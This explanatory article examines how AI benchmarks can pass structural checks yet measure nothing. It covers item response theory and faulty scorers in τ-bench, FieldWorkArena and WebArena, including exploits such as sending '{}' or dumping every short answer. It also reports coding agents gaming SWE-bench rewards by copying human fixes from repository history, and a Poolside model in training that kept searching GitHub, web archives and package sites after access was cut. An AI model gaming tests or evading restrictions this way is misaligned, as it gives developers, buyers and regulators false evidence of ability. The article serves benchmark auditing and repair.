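# How AI benchmarks can pass structural checks and still measure nothing

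## What a benchmark is made of and what a structural check can see

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to measure and compare what AI systems can do. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators increasingly treat them as evidence about capability and risk. Most readers see only a benchmark's leaderboard, which ranks systems by score.

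A benchmark can have all its parts and still produce scores that don't measure ability. Known cases include scorers that give credit for an empty answer, metadata that reveals the answer, questions that a model can answer without reading them, and machine-written items that test nothing. Such a benchmark passes a completeness check because no part is missing.

### One item from file to leaderboard

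The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, which is one question or task and any material that comes with it. One item in bAbI, a 2015 collection of toy reasoning tasks, states that sheep, cats and wolves are afraid of mice, that mice are afraid of wolves, and that Emily is a wolf. The question is what Emily is afraid of, and the gold answer, or key, is "mouse". The item belongs to bAbI's fifteenth task, which is meant to test basic deduction.

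An item is stored as a record with named fields. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) sets out one format for these records, used by OpenEval, a public archive of more than 160,000 items. Each record must have a non-blank benchmark name and a non-blank input (here the little story and its question). The contributor must also supply the benchmark's version and the references, which are the gold answers the scorer will use. Tags, links and the contributor's name are optional.

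A harness is the software that presents items to a system, runs it and passes its output to the scorer. It wraps Emily's story in a prompt, perhaps with instructions or a few solved examples, sends the prompt to the model and collects the text that comes back. These choices can change the score considerably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, because of differences in the harness.

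The scorer turns the response into a number. For the wolf item, one line of code can return 1 if the response is "mouse" and 0 otherwise. Other benchmarks use a suite of software tests or a second model that acts as judge. Even the one-line scorer needs care, because strict matching would give 0 to the correct answer "She is afraid of mice". The harness repeats the process for every item and averages the results to get the model's leaderboard score.

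Some benchmarks also come with calibration data, which are responses the makers collect from a set of reference models or people to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. These estimates can differ from the question writers' judgments. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, based on the results of 22 models. NIST's *New Report* describes only a weak relation between those estimates and the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

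### What a structural check inspects

A structural check tests only form. Every Eval Ever, the archive of evaluation results that Batzner and his co-workers built, runs one on every record a contributor submits. The software compares the record with a schema, a written definition of the format, to confirm that the required fields are present, each value has the right data type, fields with a fixed list of allowed values use only those values, and the parts of the record are consistent with each other. A bot can then confirm that every file the record refers to exists, and it warns about duplicates. A comparable check on a benchmark's items would also confirm that each answer key is one of the options and that the scorer runs without crashing.

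Such checks are useful. By May 2026 the archive covered 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats, and nobody could compare results across them without a common form. But a record can have the correct form regardless of what its score means. The archive is right to keep both LLaMA results as valid records, because each accurately reports a run, but someone still has to read the metadata to learn that the two scores are not comparable.

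A field can also be correctly formatted and still hold a wrong value. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to fill in Croissant files, a standard format for describing datasets that the machine learning conference NeurIPS made compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Fewer than 1% of the extractions broke the schema, but when 22 annotators compared pre-filled values with the source papers, 16.6% of their ratings marked the value as partly or wholly wrong. The two percentages cover related but not identical sets of records, so they do not give an exact ratio, but that difference cannot explain so wide a gap. OpenEval's designers likewise expect that their validator can reduce submission errors but that the accuracy of the content needs separate quality control.

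An annotator can at least find a wrong metadata value by opening the source paper. An item is useful for measurement if systems with more of the ability are more likely to get it right, and no file contains that relation between the item and the systems. Suppose someone shuffles the answer keys among the questions of a sound four-option test. Every key is still a letter from A to D, each letter is as common as before, and the scorer still runs. A structural check gives the same result for the shuffled test as for the original, although the shuffled test no longer measures anything.

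### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. They call the attribute a test is meant to reflect a construct. Anxiety and deductive ability are both constructs, and nobody can observe either directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". People can draw several inferences from a single test, some sound and some not. Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what the scores mean, since a score depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. Messick (1990) had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is a matter of degree.

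Nobody can judge whether a benchmark is valid until someone states what its scores are supposed to show. For example, in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on questions of that kind. They are less satisfied when people interpret its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", even though the items and scores are the same.

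Work at NIST draws a more statistical distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the file, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

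Messick described two main ways for an interpretation to fail. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make it harder for poor readers, whatever they know about the subject, while stray clues in the format make a test easier for whoever notices them. Similarly, a strict output format can make a benchmark harder, and a file name that contains the answer makes it easier.

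The wolf item seems to have a problem of this sort. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* includes a factor analysis of roughly 1,000 items from the same bAbI task. Factor analysis uses the pattern of right and wrong responses to group items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail. The gold answer almost completely determined an item's group, though it should have had little effect if the items tested only deduction. All 240 "sheep" items fell into one group, all 225 "mouse" items and 221 of the 224 "cat" items into a second, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items into a third. Models therefore seem to differ on this task partly in how readily they name particular animals as frightening. A model that ignores the story and answers "wolf" gets the Emily item wrong but some other item right. The analysis shows only a potential misalignment, and deduction may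 still account for some of the differences between models. The fields of the records are all filled correctly and contain no sign of the problem.

### Discriminating power

Discriminating power is how well an item, or a whole benchmark, separates systems that have more of the ability being tested from systems that have less. The oldest way to estimate it for an item is the item-total correlation. An analyst runs several models on the benchmark and computes the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the models that get the item right are mostly the ones that do well overall.

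An item correlates a little with the total even if it is pure noise, because the total includes it. In a suite of 100 equally noisy items, this effect alone produces an average correlation of about 0.1. The item-rest correlation removes the effect by subtracting the item from the total first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports this statistic for 567 MMLU items and 66 models. One item reached 0.84, and its success rate rose steadily from the weakest group of models to the strongest. Others were near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them. A negative value is a reason to check the item for an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

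A high correlation among items shows only that they have something in common, so Cronbach and Meehl objected to test manuals that listed such figures under the heading of validity. If every item in a suite leaked its answer in the same way, systems that exploited the leak would do well on all of them. The item-rest correlations would be high, but the suite would measure the ability to find the leak.

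### The item response model

Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, describes discriminating power as the shape of a curve. Its two-parameter model, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, credit to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system answers the item correctly, and θ (theta) is the system's ability. Nobody observes θ directly, and its scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average ability of the tested systems to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on the same scale at which a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability around that point. The exponential function, exp, is used here to keep P between 0 and 1.

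When a = 1, a system one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system one unit below it succeeds 27%. When a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. When a = 0, the difference between θ and b drops out of the formula, so every system has a 50% chance of success. When a is negative, stronger systems are less likely to succeed than weaker ones.

A system that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so the model has to be adjusted for multiple-choice items. Land and Bikel use a fuller model with a floor c and a ceiling d, so that P runs from c for very weak systems to d for very strong ones. A four-option item with an arbitrary key has a floor and a ceiling of 0.25, so its curve is flat.

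The model also gives a measure of how much a single response reveals about θ, called Fisher information. For a right-or-wrong response, it equals the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the response. The variance is P(1 − P), and the slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance leaves

information = a²P(1 − P).

With a = 1, the information peaks at 0.25 when P = 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 at P = 0.98. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on the design of AI evaluations, explains that a question a model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, reveals almost nothing about the model's ability.

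Information adds up over items, provided that the responses are independent once ability is fixed. The standard error of the ability estimate is then roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The Stanford chapter lists a standard error of 0.3 as a common point at which to stop testing, and reaching it takes a total of about 11.1. The number of items this requires depends heavily on what the items are like:

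| Discrimination (a) | Chance of a correct answer (P) | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.98 | about 0.02 | 567 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

An item at P = 0.98 is too easy for the system being tested but may be very informative about a weaker one, whereas an item with a = 0 is uninformative about every system, whatever its difficulty. Analysts can't always tell the two apart from response data. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 items and dropped 1,685 of the items (8%) before fitting their model because every generative model in the panel had given the same answer. On most of these, all the models were right. The dropped items couldn't help rank that panel, but the responses don't show whether they would separate weaker models. Estimating a for real benchmarks takes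 responses from many models of varied ability.

### A leaderboard made of chance

Suppose a benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions are grammatical, every field is filled in, and every answer key is a letter from A to D. But whoever built the file assigned the keys without regard to the content of the questions.

Whatever a model answers, it has one chance in four of matching the key on each question. Its expected score is therefore 25 out of 100, whether it is the best model available or a program that picks letters at random. The score follows a binomial distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 4.3 points. If ten models take the suite and their scores are independent, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 3.1 standard deviations, or about 13 points. A typical result has a top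 score near 32%, a bottom score near 18%, and a gap of about two points between first and second.

Ten chance scores look like a leaderboard, and a hasty significance test may support the ranking. Under the usual test, a difference of 12 points between two models chosen in advance is significant at the 5% level, but the best and worst of ten chance scores differ by more than 12 points over half the time. An analyst who corrects for picking the two extremes would require a difference of about 19 points.

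Real models do not answer independently. They learn from similar data and tend to choose the same options, which narrows the spread of scores. If every pair of models agreed on 70 of the 100 items, the expected gap between the top and bottom scores would be about 8 points instead of 13, but the ranking would still be meaningless.

Running the benchmark again may not expose the problem, because a model that gives the same answers every time will get the same score. But a second set of 100 items with equally arbitrary answer keys would rank the models in an unrelated order.

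In this pure form the fault is fairly easy to spot, because all the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding 100 items so easy that every model gets them right hides the fault by raising the average to 62.5%. The ten scores then range from about 59% to about 66%, which is unremarkable for a benchmark of moderate difficulty, even though none of the 200 items distinguishes the models by ability.

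### How often benchmark papers address this

A paper that introduces a benchmark could guard against such a result by explaining why its scores should be interpreted as intended and by reporting their uncertainty. In a review led by the University of Oxford and published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

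The first figure is, if anything, too high, because the reviewers counted papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The classification also involved judgement. When two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covers no papers after 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

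## τ-bench and FieldWorkArena: credit for an empty answer

A benchmark's scores can be meaningless even when every answer key is correct. *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra, tests customer service agents. These are language models that work through a task in several steps by calling software tools. A second model, GPT-4, plays the customer, and the agent has to handle the customer's request while following a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

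The airline agent has six tools that change the booking database and seven that don't. The policy sets rules for refunds, baggage and flight changes, some of which depend on the cabin class or the customer's membership tier. The software blocks some violations, such as payment from an account that isn't in the customer's profile, but it allows others, so an agent can make database changes that break the policy.

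Two good agents may word a conversation differently and look things up in a different order, so Yao and colleagues score the outcome and ignore the route. Each task comes with a list of the changes a correct agent would make to the database. Some tasks also list facts that the agent must tell the customer. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct changes would produce, and r_output is 1 if every required fact appears somewhere in the agent's messages. Otherwise they are 0. In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the two options.

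### How doing nothing passes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks, including τ-bench, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Anthropic had already reported τ-bench results when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhu and colleagues ran a null agent, a program that returns without doing anything, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

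In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable, so the policy requires the agent to refuse. The target database is therefore identical to the starting one. The null agent changes nothing, so its final database matches the target and r_action is 1. The task also requires no specific text in the agent's messages, so r_output is 1. The product is 1, a full pass, even though the null agent never opened the reservation, applied the refund rules, or replied to the customer.

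The task file contains no error for a reviewer to correct, because leaving the database unchanged is the right outcome. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks on all ten of their task set-up checks, which include manual verification of the answers, a reference solution and a database reset between runs. The benchmark lost points on their scoring checks, one of which is whether the target state is too complex for a trivial action to reach.

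Yao and colleagues had searched for faulty tasks too. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task with a zero or low success rate. This is a good way to find ambiguous or impossible tasks, but it can miss tasks that an idle program can pass, because those may well have high success rates. They also warned that a reward of 1 might not mean the agent had succeeded, since it could process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, but they did not estimate how many passes were unearned.

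### Nineteen tasks out of 50

With 50 airline tasks, 38% is 19 tasks. An agent that scores 40% has passed 20. It may have passed those 19 by doing nothing and solved only one of the other 31, or it may have solved 20 of the 31 and failed each of the 19 by making a forbidden change.

| Airline tasks passed | Score | Possible passes among the 31 tasks that the null agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 0 to 19 |
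| 20 | 40% | 1 to 20 |
| 35 | 70% | 16 to 31 |
| 45 | 90% | 26 to 31 |

The ambiguity is worst at low scores, which were typical of agents in 2024. Yao and colleagues' agent based on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed about 35% of the airline tasks, or an average of 17.5 out of 50, while the null agent passed 19. This difference is too small to show that doing nothing is the better policy, because the standard error with 50 tasks is about 7 percentage points. The more serious problem is that the GPT-4o agent could have earned its score without passing any of the 31 tasks that required action.

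Even if all of GPT-4o's passes came from the other 19 tasks, it still failed one or two of them on average. An agent can fail these tasks only by changing the database when it should not, so they do catch a real error. An agent can also earn its pass, for example by reading the reservation and refusing the refund for the right reason. The null agent's 38% is therefore an upper limit on the credit any agent gets for inaction, not the amount by which every score is inflated, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as an overestimate of 38%.

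The same scoring rule affects the shop tasks much less, because few of them call for a refusal. The null agent passes about 7 of the 115. GPT-4o passed about 61%, or 70 tasks, so at least 63 of its passes came from tasks that the null agent fails.

τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The null agent does the same thing every time, so its score is the same for any k. On the airline tasks GPT-4o starts below 38% and can't rise as k increases, which means that a measure intended to reward consistency can only preserve or widen the null agent's lead.

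### Listing every possible answer

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. The scorer checks whether each required fact appears as a string anywhere in the agent's messages, and it deducts nothing for extra text. If a task needs no change to the database and the required text is a database entry, or something as short as "4", a large enough dump will contain that text and pass.

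The agent that lists the data gets most of that 40% by leaving the database unchanged, so it passes every task the null agent passes. Listing the data adds 2 percentage points on the airline tasks (one task) and 3.6 points on the shop tasks (about four tasks). Giving credit for listing is a flaw in τ-bench, but a much smaller one than giving credit for doing nothing.

Both weaknesses also appear in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that the model judging those tasks accepts an empty reply. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fixed reply that passes many WebArena tasks whose answer is a small number or a yes or no. The reply lists the numbers from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a".

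The two flaws need separate repairs. A scorer can block the dump by accepting only one short answer in a designated field, but the null agent still passes tasks with no required answer. A new version of a benchmark may therefore fix one flaw and keep the other. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes this domain as one where both the agent and the simulated customer can call tools, as in real technical support. If a telecom task starts with a fault that someone has to repair, an agent that does nothing leaves the fault in place and should fail. But adding a domain does not by itself change how the airline tasks score an agent that does nothing. Anyone comparing scores across versions needs the null agent's score on each version.

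### FieldWorkArena's validator

The null agent fails 31 of τ-bench's airline tasks, but FieldWorkArena had a check that almost any agent could pass on every task. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University for agents that monitor factories, warehouses and shops. The agent receives photographs, videos and work manuals, and must answer questions such as whether anyone in a picture is missing a safety vest, or how often a forklift came within two metres of a worker. One annotator set each answer key and two others verified it.

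In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Hao Wang, audited eight prominent agent benchmarks by trying to score highly without doing the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's program scored about 100% on six of them. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*, a newsletter article about the audit, reports that an agent could pass all 890 FieldWorkArena tasks by sending {}, an empty object in the JSON data format. This worked because the validator checked only that the agent had sent something and never compared the message with the answer key. (Takahashi and colleagues' own breakdown adds up to 886 tasks.)

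Such a check can't distinguish better systems from worse ones, because any system that sends a message passes every item. The three annotators' work on the keys doesn't affect the result, because the validator never uses the keys.

Takahashi and colleagues got the scores in their paper from a separate program instead of the validator. They saved a log of each run and passed it to this program, in which a language model compares the agent's answer with the key and can give partial credit. Five models scored between 0.35 (GPT-4o) and 0.52 (GPT-5.2). A check that passes everything would have given them all 1, so the empty-object result does not discredit these scores, though it would discredit any score that a user took directly from the validator.

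The separate program has a milder problem. Takahashi and colleagues observed that it rarely rejects a correct answer but often accepts a wrong one. An earlier method had failed correct answers for being wordy, so they adjusted the program to accept a long reply if it contains the required information anywhere. That adjustment may also pass an agent that lists several possible answers, as in τ-bench.

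It is unclear whether Fujitsu has repaired the validator. In its *FieldWorkArena* code repository, Fujitsu used to instruct users to email their results to the organisers. On 22 April 2026 it added a scoring script that takes both the agent's results and the answer keys as inputs, so users can now calculate a score that depends on the answers. The accompanying list of updates does not mention the validator, and neither does the list on the *FieldWorkArena* project page, where the last entry, from August 2025, concerns ambiguous wording in the questions.

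### Tasks where inaction is right

One way to repair τ-bench would be to delete the 19 tasks. Wang and colleagues' checklist for BenchJack, their automated auditing tool, would support this, because it has benchmark makers run a null agent on every task and treats any score above zero as a flaw. This rule would have caught FieldWorkArena's validator immediately, but it would also flag the 19 τ-bench tasks, whose answers are correct.

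A customer service agent must be able to refuse a refund that the policy forbids. If every task in the benchmark called for action, an agent that granted every request would never lose points for doing so, and an airline that relied on the score might not discover the problem until it had paid the refunds. FieldWorkArena also has tasks where the agent may need to take no action, such as those that tell it to file a report for each safety violation in a video, if there are any. When the video shows no violation, the agent should file no report.

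These tasks are worth keeping, provided that readers can see what an agent scores by doing nothing. The simplest way to show this is to publish the null agent's score next to the others, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. A reader who sees 38% for the null agent and 35% for GPT-4o will not mistake the second figure for evidence of skill. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with a result they could count as a trivial baseline, which was from a search engine. As an example of good reporting, they wrote up a run on BIRD, a benchmark for database queries, in which the null agent scored 0%. It would also help to report τ-bench results separately for the 19 tasks the null agent passes and the 31 it fails.

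Benchmark makers can run the same test before release. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks drawn from researchers' own working sessions, validates each task partly by scoring an empty delivery, which should get close to zero. That threshold is reasonable because every task there requires the agent to deliver something. The validation also scores a fabricated delivery that looks complete but has false content, which should score clearly below the work of real agents. The fabricated delivery is the harder test, because a scorer that checks only whether a document contains text would reject the empty delivery and accept the fabricated one.

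A baseline shows how much credit an agent can get for doing nothing, but it can't distinguish an agent that refused a refund for good reason from one that was idle. To do that, the scorer needs evidence of what the agent did. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, which has 191 long tasks for which people have mapped out in advance the evidence an agent may need. The harness records every tool call, and the scorer gives credit for calls that obtain some of this evidence or help the agent obtain it. TAE-Bench uses the record to measure efficiency, but in a refund task the same method could show whether the agent had opened the reservation and seen the ticket type before refusing. If the policy were in a separate document, the scorer could require the agent to open that too.

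An agent could still take these steps and then refuse every request. Pairing the tasks would fix this. Two customers would make the same request, one with a refundable ticket and one without, and the agent would get credit only if it handled both correctly. An agent that always refused or always gave a refund would fail every pair.

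## SWE-bench: answers left in the repository history

SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks that researchers at Princeton University released in 2023, became a standard measure of how well AI systems fix software. Every task has at least one test that fails until someone repairs the code, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit. But the history of the repository supplied with a task could contain the repair that a human programmer had made.

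### From a fixed bug to an item

Each SWE-bench item begins as a bug that someone has already fixed. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs in public projects by opening an "issue". A programmer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, often with new tests. SWE-bench contains pairs of issues and the pull requests that fixed them, taken from 12 projects written in Python. More than a third of the pairs come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

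The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the human repair. It edits the code without seeing the tests. The scorer then runs two groups of tests on the result, and the agent has to pass them all. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent broke anything else.

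OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra, in which a function crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right expression. The scorer never compares the agent's code with the gold patch (the human programmer's fix), so any working solution can pass.

### What the developers checked in 2024

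Some items were less clear than the SymPy one. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the issue describes a setting called "copy" that has no effect. The test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI suspected that such items made agents look less capable than they were, and worked with SWE-bench's makers to remove them.

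OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and had three of them review each of 1,699 randomly chosen items. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a repair would take and could report any other major problem. OpenAI dropped an item if even one developer gave a rating of 2 or 3 or reported a major problem, which removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI then selected 500 of the rest, favouring those estimated to take more than an hour, and called the set SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

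Both ratings concern faults that make a good agent fail. Developers could have used the comment field to report faults that let a bad agent pass, and OpenAI's own example of a comment was a test that is easy to game. But the review did not ask anyone to inspect the agent's software environment, so a developer could read the issue, the tests and the gold patch carefully without learning that the agent would also have access to the gold patch.

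### What the history contained

A repository stores a project's files and a record of every saved change, or commit. Each commit has a short description and the exact lines added and removed. To prepare an item, SWE-bench's software downloaded the whole repository and set the files back to the commit before the repair. It also cut the link to the online original, but the record of later changes could remain on the disk. An agent could search that record for words from the issue, find the repair and copy it. Since the pull requests included the new tests, the agent might find those as well.

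Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, warned about this in July 2025, when it published smaller versions of the SWE-bench environments. In one Django item, the history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to that item. Epoch's engineer thought a model should have the earlier history, as a human developer would, but not the later history. The engineer suspected that a model could still reach later changes through the labels that mark new releases, or through commits left over after the reset. This seemed unlikely to matter with the models of the time, so Epoch left the history in to keep its copies identical to the originals.

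*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a public report of the leak, posted on SWE-bench's GitHub page the same year. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, confirms that the maintainers have since removed the later history from the Verified environments. A completeness check would have missed this leak because it looks for missing parts, and the later history was an extra part.

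### Why OpenAI dropped Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, and advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and models trained on the answers, but not the history leak.

OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 items, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the issue never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked items that a strong model often failed. But the faulty items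 still number 82, or 16% of Verified, and all of them had passed review by three developers in 2024.

One of the 82 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a new function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails.

To check whether models had been trained on the answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every item, for up to 15 turns each. Every model could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the issue for some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both for a Django item when given only the item's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added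 this setting around version 4.1.

The faulty items turned out to be useful because a model that supplies a name missing from the issue has either made a lucky guess or got the name from somewhere else. A pass on one of these items is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a pass on a sound item.

### The same leak in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, the benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 codebases, 18 of which are private code acquired from startups. The others have copyleft licences, which the makers chose because such licences restrict the use of the code to train commercial models. A typical solution changes 107 lines in four files. A professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and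 confirmed that the problem could be solved.

The licences seem to have reduced memorisation. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But a licence doesn't stop an agent from reading a repair that is already on the disk. The SWE-bench Pro environments also contained the later history, which a user had reported in 2025, before OpenAI made its recommendation.

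The leak inflated a model's score at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. The model had learned to search the repository history for the repair and copy it. Reinforcement learning, the method used to train it, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and a copied repair passes the tests as well as an original one.

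After Poolside deleted the later history, the agent searched for the project on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, it tried web archives and the sites that distribute finished software packages. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to block all web access, because some benchmarks need it and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. They also found the history leak in several related benchmarks that other groups built in the same way.

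### Cursor's measurement

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried to measure how often agents find an existing fix instead of working it out. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read the complete records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max, an Anthropic model at its highest effort setting. The auditor had no information about which attempts had passed. It classified the fix as retrieved in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the model found the fix online in 57% and in the repository history in 9%.

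Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to sites that distribute software packages. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) had run a narrower test at Amazon that removed only the later history.

| Source | Access removed | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | All history and most of the web | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
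| Jain | All history and most of the web | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Later history only | Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |

Agents often look up answers that they could have worked out, so the drop in score is a better guide than the 63% to how much retrieval helped. With open access, Opus 4.8 Max solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and it had retrieved the fix in about 401 of those. With access closed, it still solved about 534. If the tasks it had failed before remained failures, it must have solved at least 298 of the 401, or about three quarters, without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, report something similar for an unnamed model. It had copied the gold patch from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of those (68%) when they blocked GitHub.

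Cursor has an interest in these results because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's models, and promotes its own benchmark, built on private code. But Composer's score fell further than any other on SWE-bench Pro, and its gap behind Opus 4.8 Max grew from about 12 points to 19. A more serious limitation is that Jain gives no error rate for the AI auditor, so the 63% is less reliable than the two pairs of scores.

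The size of the drop also depends on how the harness prompts the model. Jain found a drop of less than one point for Opus 4.6, an older model. Gupta and colleagues found a drop of almost seven points for the same model, even though they closed only one of the two routes. Their harness prompts Anthropic's models to make 50 or more tool calls per task. Jain noticed that models looked for the fix more often when prompted to keep working without stopping, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

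Removing the later repository history affects some models' scores far more than others', so it can change their ranking. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tests eight models before and after this removal on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in other programming languages. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Rankings based on the original scores therefore partly reflect how much each model searches the history.

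### File names in the issue text

An issue can also give away part of the answer. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked 199 Verified issues and found that 63 (31.7%) named a file the human programmer had changed. This leak is much milder, because the agent still has to work out what to change in the file, but finding the right file in a large project is a good part of the work.

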